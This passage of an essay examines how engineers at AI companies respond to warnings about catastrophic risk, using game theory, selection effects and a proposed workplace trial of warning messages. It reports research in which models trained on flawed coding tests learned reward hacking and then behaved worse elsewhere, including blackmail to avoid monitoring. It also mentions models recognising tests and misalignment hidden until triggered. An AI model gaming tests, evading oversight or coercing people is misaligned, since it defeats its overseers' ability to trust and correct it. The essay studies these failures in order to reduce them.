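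The dismissals could still change what other employees do. An engineer who believes the researchers will conclude that raising concerns can end her career. If she believes OpenAI instead, she may conclude only that she must follow the rules on sensitive information. Even then, she might hesitate to answer an outside evaluator's question if she can't tell which kind of answer led to the dismissals. In Rogers's terms, her response costs have risen although her view of the danger is the same. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's handling of their departure had already discouraged open disagreement, but nobody has published a count of the concerns staff raised before and after.

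### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Many people who stay at AI companies believe that leaving would not stop the technology. This belief can be fatalism, a serious reason to stay or an excuse for a comfortable life, depending on who holds it and what they do with it.

In the fatalistic version, people reason that since they can't stop AI, they may as well take part. Elon Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had come to see its arrival as inevitable and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant." *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him. Musk may be right that one person abstaining changes little, but he left out other options, such as working on safety or supporting limits that would apply to everyone.

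A more careful argument is that a responsible company should lead because somebody will. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless company leads and 20 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company competes, it has an even chance of leading, and the risk falls to 25 percent. But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If that adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is

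0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 6 = 31 percent,

which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. The numbers are invented, but they show that it isn't enough for the company to be safer than its rivals. The safety it adds must also outweigh any extra haste.

People can partly check the first condition. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened important commitments. By those grades, Anthropic's lead over its closest competitors is small, though a letter grade is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify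 pressing ahead.

Some employees who believe their work reduces AI risk have obvious doubts about it. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote on an online forum that this work reduces the overall risk, but that there is about a one in four chance it is a terrible mistake. This is one person's testimony, but someone looking only for an excuse to do the work would probably have sounded more certain.

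The same argument can also be a rationalization, a respectable reason people give for something they want to do anyway. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed researchers at leading AI labs off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that their motives for building advanced AI included optimism about humanity's future and a belief that the technology was inevitable. Some also wanted to secure their own futures in case AI left most people in a "permanent underclass". Researchers with that last motive have a strong reason to believe that advanced AI is inevitable.

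Soares and his co-author think explanations based on money and status are somewhat overdone. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they put more weight on unwarranted optimism, a culture used to extreme risks, and people who accept the argument without really feeling that it is true. They suspect that the appeal to China is partly an afterthought, since OpenAI's founders did not give that reason at the start. However, Chinese developers are now much closer to the leading American companies, so someone could have sincerely adopted the reason later.

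One way to test whether a reason is an excuse is to imagine that it no longer applies. If an engineer keeps building only because others would build the system without her, she should welcome a reliable agreement that stops everyone. If she then finds a new objection to slowing down, the rivals were probably not her main reason. By this test, signing *Pacing the Frontier* counts slightly in someone's favour. Lobbying matters more because it affects whether limits become law. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. That is evidence about the company, whose engineers may have had no say in its lobbying.

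### When slowing down depends on others

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs" at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Game theorists call a situation like this an assurance game, in which each player will cooperate only if confident that enough others will.

Suppose that three companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and that slowing down reduces the danger only if all three do it. A company values the possible outcomes as follows:

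- racing is worth 4 points
- slowing down together with both of the others is worth 6
- slowing down while another company races is worth 1

If the company thinks there is a probability q that both of the others will slow down, then slowing down is worth

6q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 5q

on average. That is more than 4 only if q is above 0.6. If each rival independently slows down with probability p, then q = p².

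| Chance that each rival slows down | Chance that both do | Value of slowing down | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 4 |
| 70% | 49% | 3.45 | 4 |
| 80% | 64% | 4.20 | 4 |
| 90% | 81% | 5.05 | 4 |

The company switches from racing to slowing down when p passes about 77 percent. The danger is the same in the second and third rows; the only change is that the company is more confident its rivals will join, which makes slowing down a more effective remedy. With five companies instead of three, it would need to be 88 percent sure that each rival would join.

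A warning can also be added to the game. Suppose it convinces the company that an uncontrolled race is worse than it thought by c points, whether or not the company itself takes part. Racing is then worth 4 − c, and slowing down alone is worth 1 − c. Slowing down is the better choice if

q > 3 / (5 + c).

With c = 2, the company needs q to be only about 0.43 instead of 0.6, so a more alarming warning makes it willing to slow down with less assurance that others will too. But if q is zero, slowing down is 3 points worse than racing, however large c is. A company or engineer certain that others will carry on can therefore believe even a very alarming warning and still see no reason to stop.

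Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve. Suppose a company that raced while the other two slowed down would earn 8 points by capturing the whole market. It would then prefer to race even if it completely trusted the others to slow down. Reassurance would not help, and an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

Which game the companies are in depends partly on what they think would happen to the winner. If a company believes that racing alone would probably end in loss of control, its payoff for doing so might fall from 8 points to 5, below the 6 it gets if they all slow down. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game. A warning can therefore help by making a lone victory less attractive and by reducing how much assurance a company needs that the others will slow down too, but someone still has to provide that assurance.

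John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know a fact, know that others know it, and so on. An engineer at OpenAI who privately favoured a slowdown could now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google at least wanted one to be possible. She still couldn't be sure that their companies would slow down when the time came, and few Chinese developers, if any, are likely to have signed. The evidence on collective efficacy from climate research is therefore relevant, although it concerns families rather than companies.

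### Who joins and who leaves

People choose whether to work at an AI company, and this can make its staff look calmer than the engineers it might have hired. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 qualified engineers are worried about catastrophe. Half of the worried ones refuse to join, so the company hires 200 of them and all 600 of the others. Over the next few years, 40 percent of its worried staff and 20 percent of the rest leave:

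worried staff who remain = 200 × 0.6 = 120

other staff who remain = 600 × 0.8 = 480

Worried people made up 40 percent of the candidates but make up 20 percent of the remaining staff, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who surveyed the company might conclude that engineers grow calmer as they learn how AI works, or that they are in denial.

An OpenAI employee wrote on a forum that many people who are very worried about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who do join often become stressed and leave. The employee also said that most colleagues have no strong beliefs about where the technology is heading and treat the work as just a job. This account is useful because few outsiders can observe these things, but it comes from one person at one company, who could not easily tell colleagues who keep quiet about their fears from those who have none.

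Concern about status may discourage other people from applying for safety work. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for someone pessimistic and opposed to progress. She thinks the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed its concerns.

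Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a company with a reputation for caution attracts worried people. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a public complaint about its safety culture, and by July 2026 he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. Moves like this make one company's staff more worried and the other's less worried, without changing the total number of worried employees. They may partly explain why the share of employees who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI.

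If the people most willing to object leave a company, those who stay have fewer allies when they want to delay a release. An engineer deciding whether to resign should weigh that loss against any attention her resignation would attract.

### Warnings, incidents, leaders and money

The cases show that some highly paid employees can accept an extreme warning and act on it, so fear of AI doesn't always end in denial. People with similar beliefs chose very different actions. It is much harder to tell whether a warning caused any of those actions.

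The timing of *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that the Hugging Face breach prompted it. But Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Nolan reports that the US government had also suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. Some employees may have wanted international rules because they feared extinction, and others because they were tired of unpredictable restrictions. David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

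Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Staff at both companies could read about the breach, so the breach alone can't explain the gap. Selection could explain it, and so could leadership, because an employee whose chief executive has signed may think that signing is safe, or even expected.

Money also makes employees' motives harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their employees a financial reason not to alarm investors. But employees might also have thought that a reputation for responsibility would help the sale. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which makes a selfish motive less likely in his case, but few others have made a choice that reveals as much about their motives.

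Many of these people both heard warnings and gave them. Coxon told Mills that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them. He may have been persuaded by that experience, by something a colleague said or by an argument he had read years before, and he may not be able to separate these influences himself.

Even two similar warnings from the same company are hard to compare. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew roughly 1 million views in two days, according to Lichtenberg, a small fraction of the attention Coxon's received. In the seven months between the two warnings, AI agents broke into real companies and public opposition to data centres hardened, so the difference in response may have had little to do with what either man wrote.

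## How to write a warning for engineers and test it

An experimenter could test wording by writing two versions of one warning that differ only in what readers learn about the remedy, then seeing which version leads to more safety work. Comparing real warnings such as Coxon's and Sharma's reveals little about the effect of wording.

### One warning in two versions

A team that trains models to write code is a good example, because researchers have measured both a danger in this work and a remedy. The team gives the model programming problems and rewards it when its code passes the tests. Some models learn to pass the tests without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

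In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. It could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into its code. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on average in unrelated scenarios, such as one where they could blackmail someone to avoid monitoring. Models that practised on a version without the loopholes ended up less misaligned. The prompt hinted at the loopholes, which made cheating easier than it might be in practice.

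Version A of the warning contains only the threat:

> Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned in other ways. In experiments, some have tried to undermine human oversight. A far more capable model that did this could escape our control and cause a catastrophe. The tests for our next training run have the same kind of loopholes, so our model could learn to cheat.

Version B continues:

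> Please close the two loopholes on the attached list before Thursday's run. In an experiment, models trained on repaired tests ended up less misaligned than models that had learned to cheat. The repair should make one known problem less likely, but it will not make a far more capable model safe, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet. It takes about four hours, and we have moved the run back a day for it. Four of our six training teams have already done it, and the other two will do it this week.

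The four hours and the six teams are invented, so a company would have to put in its own real figures or leave those lines out.

| Line | Finding behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating can lead to other misalignment | Researchers preferred technical, empirical texts | Weak: a small survey of what they liked |
| A capable model could cause a catastrophe | Severity changes attitudes and intentions | Moderate, but uncertain for behaviour |
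| Our own tests have the loopholes | Stressing susceptibility too has clearer effects on behaviour | Moderate: mostly health messages |
| Close two loopholes before Thursday | Warnings work better for one-time actions | Moderate: a comparison between studies |
| Repaired tests led to less misalignment | Evidence that a remedy works strengthens a warning | The best supported, though mostly by health studies |
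| Four hours, and a later run | People act more readily when acting takes less effort | Mixed: security surveys found no effect |
| Other teams are doing it | Parents who expected public support favoured climate policy more | Weak: a correlation |
| This will not make a far more capable model safe | None; honesty requires it | Nobody has tested its effect |

An experiment on developers also gives some support for the request itself. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that contained two security flaws. Those who learned that the researchers were interested in security were eight times as likely to find flaws as those who received no special instruction. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

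Nobody in that experiment read a frightening message, so a plain request may achieve much of what a warning is meant to, at least for a task that takes one sitting. Making the request specific seems to matter less within fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 for messages with a single specific goal and 0.26 for messages with several vague goals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

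Writers who don't know which action to request could borrow the bow-tie analysis that Lee and colleagues used with the IBM developers. A team writes the risk in the middle of a page, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, then adds controls to prevent each cause or limit each consequence. Here the risk is that the model learns to cheat. One cause is a loophole in the tests, which the team can repair. One consequence is that a misaligned model reaches customers, which an audit before release could prevent. The IBM developers often had no reliable way to check whether their controls worked, so many teams would struggle to write the line about evidence honestly.

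The sender may matter too. In a 2012 study by Umeh, included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, a warning had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a highly credible source and 0.06 when it came from a less credible one. With 134 women in each comparison, chance could explain the gap. Still, a company could reasonably ask an engineer who has already repaired her own team's tests to send the warning.

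### What an honest warning can promise

A writer may want to cut the last two sentences of version B because they could make a reader wonder why she should spend four hours on something that falls short.

Fear-appeal researchers would probably classify the second-to-last sentence as negative efficacy information. Bigsby and Albarracín gave that label to the true statement that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. The statement comes from a study by Smerecnik and Ruiter, in which a stronger threat had an effect of −0.19 on people who read the discouraging message and 0.76 on people who read that condoms work. Each comparison included only 30 people.

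In the larger collection, however, warnings that cast doubt on the remedy had an average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons, compared with 0.18 for warnings that didn't discuss whether it works. So admitting a remedy's limits may do little harm. But none of the studies Bigsby and Albarracín collected combined encouraging and discouraging efficacy information, as version B does, so that version's effect is unknown.

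Three claims about a remedy need quite different evidence:

- **"This solves the problem."** Someone would have to show that the method works on systems far more capable than today's, including systems that recognise when people are testing them. Nobody can show this yet.
- **"This lowers the risk."** This requires a comparison in which similar models fail less often with the measure than without it.
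- **"This gives early warning."** A test must catch a useful share of dangerous models, even if nobody knows how to repair the ones it catches.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4 percent.

An engineer who ran this test could reasonably say that a pass lowers the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, but not that the model is safe.

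Some claims of the second kind now have measured evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents worked on one failure at a time, trying to improve a model's scores on several public tests. A separate test, hidden from the agents, checked whether the improvement carried over beyond the public tests. For all ten failures, the leading method produced a better score on the hidden test than the untreated model's. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

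In an early study on a much stronger model, an agent spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The unfinished model's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. An engineer who thinks alignment work never achieves anything measurable would have to reconsider.

However, Chen and colleagues describe the tests as proxies for what a model would do in use. They did not check whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is what many teams do next. The approach also needs a test for each failure, so it can't reduce a failure that nobody has thought to measure. An accurate summary would be "this training reduced deception in the tests we ran, including one it wasn't designed for", rather than "this makes our model honest".

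A remedy can appear to work while making the problem worse. Jose and Stastny also gave models a large set of invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that learning to cheat would then have no wider effects. In questioning and debate, the models' answers seemed to reflect this view. Yet after they learned to cheat, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common interventions can also hide misalignment that reappears when something in the context triggers it.

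A simpler method did work in the same experiment. Jose and Stastny told models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, and models that cheated under this instruction stayed about as well aligned as models that never cheated. But they cite Golechha and colleagues, who measured no benefit from such instructions in the models they tested. That is one reason for version B to recommend repairing the tests instead. Repairs are also limited because engineers can close only the loopholes they find.

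Engineers can check some of this themselves, because both groups of researchers have made their test environments public. A sceptical team that reruns a small version of the experiment would have better grounds for believing in the remedy than if it had only read a sentence about it in an email.

### Whether it is right to frighten colleagues

Simpson reduces a fear appeal to the argument that X is something to fear, so people should do Y to prevent it. He accepts the argument when X is a real danger and Y does prevent it, as when a doctor tells a smoker to quit. It is a fallacy when the fear has no basis in fact, as in the claim that vaccines cause autism, so parents should refuse them.

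The danger of AI catastrophe is unproven, unlike that of smoking, but it has not been refuted, as the link between vaccines and autism has. The remedies are also partial. A fair version of the argument would therefore be that X might happen and that Y would make it somewhat less likely. Simpson's standard also requires the fear to be proportionate, which is hard to judge when experts' estimates differ so widely. A writer who quotes only the most alarming estimate chooses how frightened readers should be and hides that choice from them.

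A true warning can still hurt people who can't act on it. Simpson cites concerns that frightening messages may convince people with low self-efficacy that they can't escape a danger, and that anti-smoking advertisements distress non-smokers needlessly. A recruiter who receives an all-staff email about extinction is in a similar position, because she has no loophole to close.

A warning may fail to move the people who most need it. Simpson describes a New Zealand advertising campaign against drunk driving that was aimed mainly at young men. After the campaign, fatal accident rates fell among women under 35 and men aged 35 to 54, but not among young men. A company's warning might likewise upset its most careful engineers without changing the careless ones.

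Fear can also interfere with people's judgement, and employees can't easily ignore a message from the manager who decides their pay. These are strong objections to manipulating engineers, for example by showing them pictures of their own children in a ruined city, but weaker objections to telling them what the company's researchers believe.

Hiding a real danger from engineers would also wrong them. An engineer who doesn't know that her work might contribute to a catastrophe can't decide whether to ask for safeguards, change jobs or refuse. People outside the company never agreed to bear the risk, and their safety depends partly on what she decides. These are reasons to tell engineers the truth, including the frightening parts, but not to make it as frightening as possible. Version A mentions catastrophe once, in plain words, and explains how it could happen.

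There is little direct evidence about burnout, because most experiments on fear appeals measure people's reactions on the same day. The OpenAI employee's account of very worried colleagues becoming stressed and leaving gives some reason for concern. Repeated warnings are probably hardest on people who feel responsible for a danger but have no authority to reduce it. A company can lower that risk by sending a warning to people who can act on it, giving them working time to do so, and sending another only when it has something new to say. It should also offer confidential support, including to safety researchers, who deal with such material every day and may be too proud to ask for help.

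### Designing the missing trial

Large workplace experiments on warnings are possible. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months and recorded who fell for them. They concluded that the training they studied was of limited value. Research on fear appeals rarely records what people do. Only one of the 54 vaccination studies that Limbu and Huhmann reviewed measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

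A trial for AI engineers would cross two levels of threat with two levels of efficacy information. One group of teams would read version A and another version B. A third group would read a short factual notice about loopholes in coding tests, and a fourth would read the same notice with the extra lines from version B. Every team would know about the danger. Two of the groups would receive no efficacy information during the trial, but nobody should tell them that the remedy is useless. Bigsby and Albarracín note that researchers generally consider it unethical to try to lower people's efficacy.

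The trial should also cover only precautions beyond those the company considers essential. If a loophole is so dangerous that every team must close it, the company should require that and study something else. All teams should get the full information once the trial ends.

A smaller fifth group would receive no message, because a reminder alone can change behaviour. The content of phishing training appeared to add nothing to the effect of a simple email nudge in one experiment (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024). Without the fifth group, researchers could mistake the effect of any reminder for the effect of a warning.

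Researchers would need to assign whole teams to each message, since engineers who sit together will discuss and forward what they receive. Some messages will still leak to other teams. If leaks reduced the difference between groups by a fifth, the trial would need 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many people to detect the difference. To limit leaks, researchers should treat teams that share a chat channel or a manager as one team.

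The trial would record behaviour for at least six months, together with signs of avoidance, fatalism and distress.

| Measure | How to record it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Hours in project records | Teams may relabel ordinary work |
| Tests run | System logs | Teams may run many easy tests |
| Loopholes found | Researchers plant some in practice environments | Covers only known kinds of flaw |
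| Concerns raised | Anonymous totals from the safety team | A rise could mean more problems or more openness |
| Avoidance | Time spent on the message, follow-up sessions declined | Well-informed people may need little time |
| Fatalism | Separate questions about what one person, a team and all companies together can achieve | A pessimistic answer may be correct |
| Distress | Short burnout survey every two months | The most distressed may already have left |

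Planted loopholes, like the flaws in Braz and colleagues' experiment, would show whether engineers find anything in the extra hours. Recording avoidance could also be useful. HR Dive reports that in the hospital phishing trial, about 75 percent of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging with the material. Researchers who only counted how many employees received the training would have missed this.

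Managers should see only results for large groups, because an engineer who fears that her employer is counting her complaints may stop complaining. An outside team should hold the data and publish the results whatever they are. It should also be able to stop the trial early, because even a well-meant intervention can do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that gave training to a random half of the employees who failed a phishing test. The training apparently made people more careless. Of those who clicked on two or more phishing emails, 801 were in the half with training and 647 in the half without. If the halves were equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 trials.

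### How many engineers it would take

The main question is whether a stronger threat has more effect when engineers also have a remedy. Let each m be a group's average on some outcome, such as safety work, in standard deviations:

interaction = (m of version B − m of notice with remedy) − (m of version A − m of notice alone)

With n people in each group, each average has a variance of 1/n. The variances of all four add up, so the standard error of the interaction is

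√(4/n) = 2/√n.

To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true interaction must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. A plausible size for it is 0.22, the gap between Tannenbaum and colleagues' averages for warnings with and without an efficacy statement. So

0.22 = 2.80 × 2/√n

n = (5.60 / 0.22)² ≈ 650.

Four such groups contain about 2,600 people. A trial would need only about 650 in total to detect an average benefit of 0.22 from the remedy information across both levels of threat. The smaller number is enough because averaging two differences partly cancels their chance variation, whereas subtracting one from the other adds it together.

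The 0.22 figure is a guess based on comparing different studies, since no single experiment measured it. If the true interaction were half as large, the trial would need four times as many people. Many engineers will also probably do no safety work while a few do a lot, which makes a given change in hours smaller when measured in standard deviations.

Assigning whole teams raises the number further, because teammates resemble one another and each extra teammate therefore adds less information. With teams of m people, researchers multiply the total by

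1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between teams. The table assumes teams of eight.

| ρ | Multiplier | People | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 3,500 | 440 |
| 0.10 | 1.70 | 4,400 | 550 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 6,200 | 780 |

Even OpenAI would struggle to supply that many engineers, so several companies would probably have to take part, each randomly assigning its own teams.

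Records of safety work from before the trial would reduce the number of people needed, because the analysis could account for teams' existing habits. If earlier and later safety work correlate at 0.7, both across teams and across individuals within teams, the unexplained variance falls to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of what it was. The trial would then need about 1,800 people instead of 3,500.

A full-sized trial would also show whether a threat without a remedy backfires. The difference between version A and the plain notice would have a margin of error of about ±0.11, so the trial would very likely detect a harmful effect of −0.2.

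### What smaller studies could teach

A single company could compare versions A and B and leave out the other groups. The average of 0.79 that Bigsby and Albarracín found for adding efficacy information to a frightening message is probably too high for this comparison. A more cautious guess is 0.4. Detecting that takes

2 × (2.80 / 0.4)² = 98 people per group,

or about 265 people in 33 teams after the adjustment for teams of eight with ρ at 0.05. The result would tell the company which message to send. It would not show whether the threat had contributed anything, since the extra lines might work just as well on their own.

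Even fewer teams can be enough when researchers measure the outcome repeatedly. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass and Pinzger (2026) followed 84 students in 14 teams through several rounds of software development. Some teams earned bonus points when automatic scanners found fewer security problems in their code, and these teams had significantly fewer problems for the amount of code they wrote. An AI company could test a similar reward alongside version B, though its engineers might learn to fix what the scanner detects and neglect other flaws.

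If the four-group trial instead had 84 people, with 21 in each group and one measurement per person, it would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction was about 1.2 standard deviations or larger. A result of "no significant interaction" would therefore be almost no evidence that the interaction is absent.

Researchers could also recruit developers online, as Braz and colleagues did, and ask each one to review a flawed test environment after reading one of the four messages. Strangers working alone don't form teams or forward messages to each other, so 2,600 developers would be enough. The study could measure the immediate effect on how carefully people look for loopholes, but it couldn't show whether engineers would still look for them six months later, when a release is late and a manager wants the tests to pass.
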